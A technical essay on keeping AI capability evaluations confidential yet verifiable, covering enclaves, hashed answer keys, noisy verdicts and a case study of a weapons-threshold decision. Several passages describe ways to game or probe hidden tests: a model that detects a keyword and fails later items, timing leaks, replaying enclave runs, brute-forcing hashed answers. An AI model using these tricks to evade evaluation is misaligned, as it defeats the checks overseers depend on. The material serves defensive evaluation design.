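The enclave slowed Llama2-7B by about 1%, which is consistent with NVIDIA's figure. It slowed BERT, a far smaller model, by 18%, probably because fixed overhead makes up more of such a short calculation. These timings are averages over only ten samples of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Multiparty computation took about 230 times as long as the ordinary run for Llama2-7B, which is much smaller than frontier models. At that rate, 300 short questions would take about an hour and generate nearly 12 terabytes of traffic.

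An enclave without a GPU is much slower. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
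| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mainly because it needs a larger machine. By the prices in the table, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the processors outside the enclave. For a test of 300 questions with 300-token responses, the enclave would need about 14 hours and the GPU between seven and eight minutes.

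Attestable Audits was designed mainly for verification rather than speed. Its enclave signs a statement linking hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions to a single result, and publishes it in a public log. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, a user can check that the model answering their prompts is the one that got the published result. The Gemini paper describes no such check, and without one a developer could submit one model for testing and sell a different one.

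The open problem for frontier models is their size. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU, but the largest models need many, with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model.

### Publishing the questions and hashing the answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test a model without an enclave or outside access to the model. Experts write questions on a sensitive subject and hash the correct answers. An organiser sends each question to the other experts, keeps those for which enough experts submit the same hash, and publishes them with their hashed answers. A developer can then test its model in-house by hashing the model's answers and comparing them with the published hashes. Nobody can calculate an answer backwards from its hash, and even the organiser never sees the answers.

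Anyone can still try to guess an answer by hashing candidates until one matches. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one core of a current consumer processor. He also mixes the question into each hash so that attackers can't reuse their work from one question on the next.

This works only if each question has very many possible answers. A question with five true-or-false statements has 32 possible answers, so an attacker would need at most 32 minutes. Even if all 322 questions of the original Virology Capabilities Test had ten statements each, a machine with 64 cores could recover the whole answer key in under four days. Questions that ask for the name of an obscure chemical are safer, because if there are 100,000 plausible names, checking them all takes 69 days on one core.

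A language model can shorten the search by ranking the guesses. If the right chemical is among its first 100 suggestions, the attacker needs less than two hours. Bricman replies that a model able to do this already has part of the knowledge. That is fair, but the hash lets an attacker without a laboratory confirm which guess is right, which they could not otherwise do. Hashed answers also become easier to recover as models improve, so the method becomes less secure as the dangerous capability it measures grows.

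Hashing also protects only the answers. Everyone can read the questions, including developers who want to train a model to fail them. A developer can also see which of its model's answers match. Bricman considers a future protocol that would reveal only how many answers are right. He points out that this would not be enough, because someone could change one answer, ask again and see whether the count goes down.

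### What a score reveals from inside an enclave

The same attack works on an enclave that releases exact scores, but a leaked grade is of little use to a developer that has no log of the questions. If the developer is honest and the enclave is sound, adding noise to the verdict therefore gives less extra protection than it does when the model runs on the developer's servers.

A dishonest developer can still use the model it submits to learn what is in the test. Suppose it suspects that a 100-item test contains a particular question. It trains one version of its model to answer that question correctly and another to get it wrong, keeping the two otherwise identical in behavior. If their exact scores differ by one item, the question is in the test. The evaluator can't inspect the weights, so it has no easy way to detect this.

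A private test limits this kind of probing, because one verdict at ε = 1 can change the developer's odds by a factor of at most 2.7. The two methods protect against different leaks:

| Where the model runs and what comes out | Can the developer read the questions? | Limit on what the result reveals about one item |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, exact score | Yes | None |
| Developer's servers, private verdict | Yes | Odds change by at most e^ε |
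| Enclave, exact score | No, if the enclave is secure | None |
| Enclave, private verdict | No, if the enclave is secure | Odds change by at most e^ε |

### An enclave that releases one noisy verdict

An evaluator could combine the two. Trask and colleagues explain enclaves with a classic puzzle that already has the right form. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They send both figures to an enclave, which announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. A threshold verdict needs the same kind of program with noise added:

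1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the threshold, the null hypothesis, the level, ε, the number of items and the grading rules, and publish them with the program's source code.
2. Both check the attestation report. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the items with their answer keys.
3. The enclave publishes hashes of the model and the item set in a public log.
4. It runs the model on every item and grades the responses.
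5. It draws the noise, adds it to the number of correct answers and compares the sum with the cut-off.
6. It signs a statement that contains the verdict, the hashes and ε, and deletes everything else.

Neither side sees the responses, the grades or the count. An auditor who has inspected the items can use their hash to confirm that the verdict came from those items.

Grading has to happen inside the enclave, but AVERI's staff did not attempt this in the pilot. For a multiple-choice test like the Virology Capabilities Test, a few lines of code can compare the model's selections with the answer key. Free-text answers need a second model to grade them, and both sides would have to approve that model.

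The enclave must also reset the model completely before each item. The privacy guarantee assumes that replacing one item can change only that item's grade. If the developer's code could remember earlier prompts, it could detect a certain word in one question and then fail all the later ones. One item could then change all 100 grades, and the guarantee would weaken from ε to 100ε. Since developers may want to hide parts of this code, the enclave should enforce the reset itself. Schnabl and colleagues similarly require a fresh enclave with empty memory for each user.

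The running time can leak information that the noise doesn't hide. A model could write very long answers whenever a question mentions a particular virus, and a developer that rents the enclave would see the run take longer. To prevent this, the program can limit the length of each answer and always release the verdict after a fixed time.

### Why someone has to check the noise

A noisy verdict is harder to audit than an exact one, which anyone with access to the grades can check by recounting. On the 100-item test at ε = 1 with a cut-off of 58.5, a model with 65 correct answers gets the verdict "below" about once in 1,500 honest draws. If an evaluator draws the noise on its own computer and announces "below" for this model, nobody can prove that it cheated, even if the true count leaks later. An evaluator under pressure from a developer could pick the verdict first and blame the noise. A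 developer that receives an unwelcome "above" can also claim that the evaluator made up the noise.

Publishing the noise afterwards would settle the argument but remove the privacy protection. If the enclave reveals that it added −1.2, readers know that the verdict "above" required at least 60 correct answers, which makes it an exact verdict with a cut-off of 60.

The parties therefore have to verify how the enclave draws the noise without seeing the draw. Attestation lets them do this because the noise program is short and public, and its hash is in the signed report. Anyone can run a copy thousands of times on made-up counts to check that it produces the right distribution. A developer can still blame an unlucky draw, and occasionally it will be right. But both sides accepted that risk when they agreed on the level of the test, and neither could have influenced the draw.

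### Stopping a second draw

Attestation shows that the enclave drew the noise correctly, but not how many times it drew it. Anyone who can restart the enclave can repeat the draw until they get the verdict they want, much as a developer could by resubmitting the same snapshot.

The party that rents the enclave is in a good position to do this. If it sees the verdict before everyone else, it can switch the enclave off and report a crash. The enclave's memory is erased when it stops, so it keeps no record of the run. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who can roll a machine back to an earlier state, but their published protocols leave out the details of replay prevention, which they say real systems would need.

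The record of earlier runs therefore has to be kept outside the enclave. Before drawing any noise, the enclave could write to the public log that it is about to produce a verdict for this model on these items, and stop if the log already contains such an entry. It would then send the verdict to the log and both parties at the same time. A genuine crash would use up the attempt, so the parties need to agree beforehand on what happens next, for example a new run with its own share of the privacy budget.

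They could also make a restart pointless by having the enclave generate the same noise whenever it runs on the same files. Each party first publishes a hash of a long secret random number, so that it can't switch to another number later, and then uploads the number with its files. The enclave generates the noise from both numbers and the hashes of the model and the items. As long as one party chooses its number at random and keeps it secret, the other can't predict or steer the noise. The model also has to give the same answers after a restart, so the program must make any random choices in the model's writing come out the same on every run.

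Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' chips so that users can pick the one they trust. Shared random numbers would help here, because if each chip added its own noise, the verdicts could contradict each other and each would add to the privacy loss. The verdicts would all agree if the chips used the same noise and the model gave the same answers on each. But the items would still be exposed if any one of the chips were insecure.

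A trivially changed model still counts as new because its hash is different. The log therefore also has to limit the total number of verdicts from the same items.

Blocking reruns is a problem because evaluations often go wrong the first time. Charnock and colleagues list the chance to rerun, adapt and debug tests as a main benefit of giving evaluators more time. In the Attestable Audits experiment, the model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, or 57.4% excluding responses that the grading program couldn't read. On a 100-item test, that gap is about six items, more than four times the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1. Someone who saw only the verdict couldn't tell that formatting had decided it. The two sides should therefore rehearse the whole run on public or disposable questions, where they can inspect every response. They should also let the enclave stop before it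 draws the noise for the verdict if too many answers on the real items are unreadable. That stopping rule depends on confidential responses, so it needs separate noise and a share of ε.

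## The Claude Mythos 5.1 weapons threshold decision

An enclave can release a noisy verdict only after someone has reduced the threshold to a count and a cut-off. Developers don't decide whether a model crosses their most serious thresholds that way. When Anthropic judged in September 2026 whether Claude Mythos 5.1 crossed its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, it combined test scores, expert ratings and its own view of the model's weaknesses.

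### Two thresholds, two findings

A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a project to develop a new weapon would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) specifies in footnotes that CB-2 concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, that the experts number in the hundreds, and that the baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

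Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as above the CB-1 threshold without being certain that it is. The system card's summary says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed sections say only that it may have them and that full confidence is difficult.

Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls below the CB-2 threshold. It still restricted access to some advanced research biology, as it had for Mythos 5 but not for weaker models such as Opus 5. A customer told only "below CB-2" would probably expect lighter safeguards than the model has.

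### The evidence for the higher threshold

| Evidence | Size | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | 3 people | Two ratings at the level of a knowledgeable specialist (3), one of 0 |
| Biology experts use the same scale | A panel | Median of 2 |
| Tabletop exercise | 5 biologists, paired with AI specialists | Generalists came close to subject specialists |
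| RNA design and prediction | 8 attempts, compared with 57 people | Better than the 75th percentile of the people |
| Predicting which altered gene-therapy capsids assemble | 8 attempts in each of 5 conditions | Better than a standard protein model |

None of the experts gave a 4, which on their scale means rare insights that few experts in the world could provide. A 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

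In the defensive tabletop exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease, and three included a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Frontier Design Group, Anthropic's partner in the exercise, concluded that generalists using the model largely made up for their missing expertise, although specialists still noticed problems that the model's output didn't include.

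Both automated tasks came from Dyno Therapeutics, and the model passed a benchmark for notable capability on each. A private test applied to those scores alone would therefore very likely have returned "above". Anthropic considers such tasks necessary but not sufficient for the decision. It gave more weight to reports from people who had worked with the model. They said the model rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak plans, sometimes misreported what a paper had found, and stated guesses as firm estimates.

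### What a private test could release

The comparison with 57 people would be the easiest to make private. Suppose an evaluator counts how many of them the model outscored, adds Tulap noise and announces "above" if the result is high enough. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 people, or 2.4 percentile points. With only 57 people, the 75th percentile is already uncertain by about 5.7 points, so the noise would increase the total uncertainty by less than a tenth.

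As in the uplift trials, this would protect the participants' scores but not the task, because everyone worked on the same hidden dataset. Anthropic also has a stricter benchmark for this task, which is to beat the best human participant. That benchmark depends on one person's score, which a private verdict would have to hide.

Private verdicts on the chemistry ratings would be nearly useless. The ratings of 3, 3 and 0 have an average of 2. If the third expert had also given a 3, the average would have been 3, and if one of the others had also given a 0, the median would have dropped from 3 to 0. One rating can move the average by up to 1.3 points, and hiding such a change at ε = 1 with Laplace noise takes a standard deviation of 1.9 points on a scale that only runs from 0 to 4. Even if dangerous and harmless models always received completely different ratings, the best private test with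 three raters and a 5% level would have these powers:

| Privacy loss | Highest possible power with three raters |
|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 76.8% |
| ε = 0.5 | 22.4% |
| ε = 0.1 | 6.7% |

Anthropic's statement that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading expert is even more fragile, because a single rating of 4 would make it false.

The tabletop exercise was too small to give a statistically significant result, even without noise. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that ordering would have had a one in ten chance of arising at random, so no ranking of the five teams could have been significant at the 5% level. The small gap between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that the model replaces specialists.

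### No null hypothesis for CB-2

Each kind of evidence has its own null hypothesis, for example that the model does no better than the 75th percentile of skilled people, or that experts would rate its help below 4 on average. None of these is the claim that CB-2 is about. Nobody should test that claim directly, because doing so would mean giving many well-funded teams a weapons project, some with the model and some with a world-leading specialist, and comparing the results.

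An evaluator could test each kind of evidence separately and combine the results by a fixed rule. If nobody took part in more than one test, each test could use the full ε. But the verdict depends on the rule, because the automated tasks put Mythos 5.1 above the threshold if one "above" result is enough, while the expert ratings keep it below if every result must be "above". With three independent tests at a 5% level, requiring only one "above" raises a false alarm up to 14% of the time. If each test has 80% power, requiring all three detects a dangerous model only 51% of the time.

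Anthropic used neither rule. It used judgement to weigh the results against each other, and relied heavily on written feedback. Adding noise can protect a count of correct answers, but written feedback such as a finding of poor strategic judgement has no count to add noise to.

A developer could still reduce its final judgement to a single bit and randomize that bit. But if the whole judgement is one record, a verdict at ε = 1 could be right at most 73% of the time for both answers. More than a quarter of the announcements could then be wrong, which would be absurd for a decision about weapons.

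### A threshold that moved

Anthropic itself has come to doubt binary thresholds. When it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these passes don't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies haven't settled the question, partly because more powerful models are out by the time the studies finish.

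The policy in force since July still lists thresholds, but Anthropic writes there that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. For future levels of capability, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, rather than a fixed list of controls.

A developer can also change a threshold's wording, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in late May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the earlier version covered models that can "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic said that its CB-2 decision was much less clear than for previous models and that, without safeguards, the model could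 significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That sounds very much like a model above the threshold as previously worded.

The new wording may well be better. Anthropic says it tracks the threat more closely, and a threshold that nearly every strong model crosses does little to distinguish them. But someone who received only a series of "below" verdicts would not know that the threshold had changed. Every verdict should therefore come with the threshold's exact text and date, neither of which needs privacy protection.

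*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic already adds protective measures before a model crosses CB-2, and proposes warning levels below that threshold. Warning levels would fit the company's practice better than a binary verdict does, but they would also require justifying more cut-offs with evidence from the same three chemists and five biologists.

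### What outsiders can check in a full report

Because Anthropic published so much detail, outsiders can agree with its CB-2 decision and still object to how it got there. There are at least four grounds for doing so:

- Three chemists are very few, especially when they disagree by three points on a four-point scale.
- The people who rated the model generally used an earlier version without safety training. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it relied on were somewhat more pronounced in that version, which would make the released model look less capable than it is.
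- The model had one million tokens and two hours of tool use for the RNA task. In a separate condition with two million tokens, 24 hours and graded reports from an older model's attempts, its scores improved on every metric. More resources might also have raised its score in the main comparison.
- The system card describes outside testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on automated AI research. It describes no independent assessment of the CB-2 decision as a whole.

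None of these objections proves the decision was wrong, but an outsider who saw only "below CB-2" could not have raised the first three. Knowing that the privacy mechanism worked perfectly would not help, because the noise it adds has nothing to do with how many chemists took part.

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is meant to make this kind of checking possible. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer following it reports which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many items the test has, how they were graded, which model version was tested and under what conditions, and how people performed on the same test. The developer also reports what evidence would prove its conclusion false, whether anyone disagreed about how to interpret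 the results, and how long there was to do so before release.

A private verdict could satisfy some of these requests. The number of items and the cut-off are public anyway, and the cut-off defines what counts as "above". But a developer that published only the verdict would leave most of the checklist blank.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate STREAM and were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. For most evaluations, two analysts scored the report separately, then settled their differences with a third. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

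Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, but only eight were met in full by any of them. The other seven went unmet in all three. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

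One of the study's examples shows how a missing detail can change a verdict. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in its own, stricter format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A bare verdict that o3 was "no better than its predecessor" would have been accurate for the easier format but misleading about the models. OpenAI stated which format it used, so a careful reader could at least suspect a problem.

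Most of the STREAM checklist doesn't apply to the expert ratings that strongly influenced the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1, because its first version covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because developers' reports on evaluations other than benchmarks did not give enough information to tell what the measured performance meant.

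### Which details are hazardous

Some of this information could be dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that publishing everything about a misuse test could give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. It recommends withholding the hazardous questions and answers and instead publishing how the evaluator built and validated the test, perhaps with synthetic examples. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are based on similar reasoning.

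This is a good reason to hide the scenarios that experts developed with Mythos 5.1, but not to hide that there were three chemists, that one of them gave a 0, or that they used an earlier version of the model. The facts that reveal the limits of the evidence mostly concern its size and quality, and they would not help anyone build a weapon.

If a hazardous detail is important to the conclusion, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The study of the three model reports counted an omitted detail as reported if the developer explained that it was sensitive and the report included such a statement.

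Developers may also have reasons for secrecy other than hazard. Anthropic's policy gives four reasons for redacting its regular risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Readers can't check whether a missing paragraph would have helped a terrorist or a competitor, so they have to rely on the developer's word or on someone who has seen the original.

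### METR's review of confidential evidence

METR has tried out this role. Between March and April 2026, it examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR confidential material, including an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of AI research, and the questions from a staff survey.

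METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. A pass or fail verdict on the conclusion would have been "pass" and would have omitted the criticism of the evidence, which is the more useful half of the review.

The main problem was the survey of 16 employees, which Anthropic primarily relied on because most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability the employees could choose was "less than 50%", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the probability was 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%".

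Five of the 16 participants initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the confidential correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR told Anthropic that the published sentence was inaccurate and expected the company to correct it. The public could not have found this error by reading the report.

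METR also worried that staff might feel pressure to sound reassuring when a colleague contacts them about an alarming answer, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Differential privacy could help here, because each record is an answer from a person with a reason to be cautious. For example, each employee could give their true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. This gives everyone a privacy guarantee of ε = 1, even against whoever collects the answers. However, the estimated number of worried employees would have a standard deviation of at least 3.8 people, so in a survey of 16 people, five worried employees would be hard to distinguish from none. Anthropic also could not ask people what they meant, and it says that some of the five had been answering a different question.

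The arrangement had other weaknesses:

- Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR was also free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only.
- METR relied partly on its own tests, and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a risky field. A reviewer who has to decide before a model's release can't use that kind of evidence.
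- METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says that it lacks the relevant expertise.

Anthropic's current policy sets out a fuller procedure, under which reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the policy requires such a review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report is heavily redacted, so a model could cross CB-2 without triggering a review.

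Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time. The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not requested one for that month's risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency, but notes that they still largely rely on what the company says about itself.

### What each audience could check

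| What the developer releases | The public and customers | An outside reviewer | The developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict | Nothing | Nothing more than the public | Whether it fits the internal evidence |
| A noisy verdict from an attested enclave | Whether the program applied the published rule and noise | Also whether the items were sound, if the evaluator shows them | The same as the public |
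| A detailed system card | Sample sizes, ratings and test conditions, and whether the conclusion follows from them | The same as the public | Whether the card matches internal records |
| Confidential evidence, for a published review | The reviewer's reasons and independence | Whether the public summary is accurate and the redactions are justified | Whether the reviewer understood the evidence |

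Regulators and rival developers see only what the public sees unless the developer gives them more. Staff can act as a check on the developer if enough of them see the evidence. Anthropic promises to show each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, and lets them report violations of the policy anonymously.

For a decision like CB-2, a detailed public report and an outside review complement each other. The public can learn from the report how many chemists took part, while a reviewer can read the scenarios those chemists rated. The reviewer would need to know enough chemistry and biology to judge whether a rating of 0 reflected a weak model or an expert who asked it the wrong questions.
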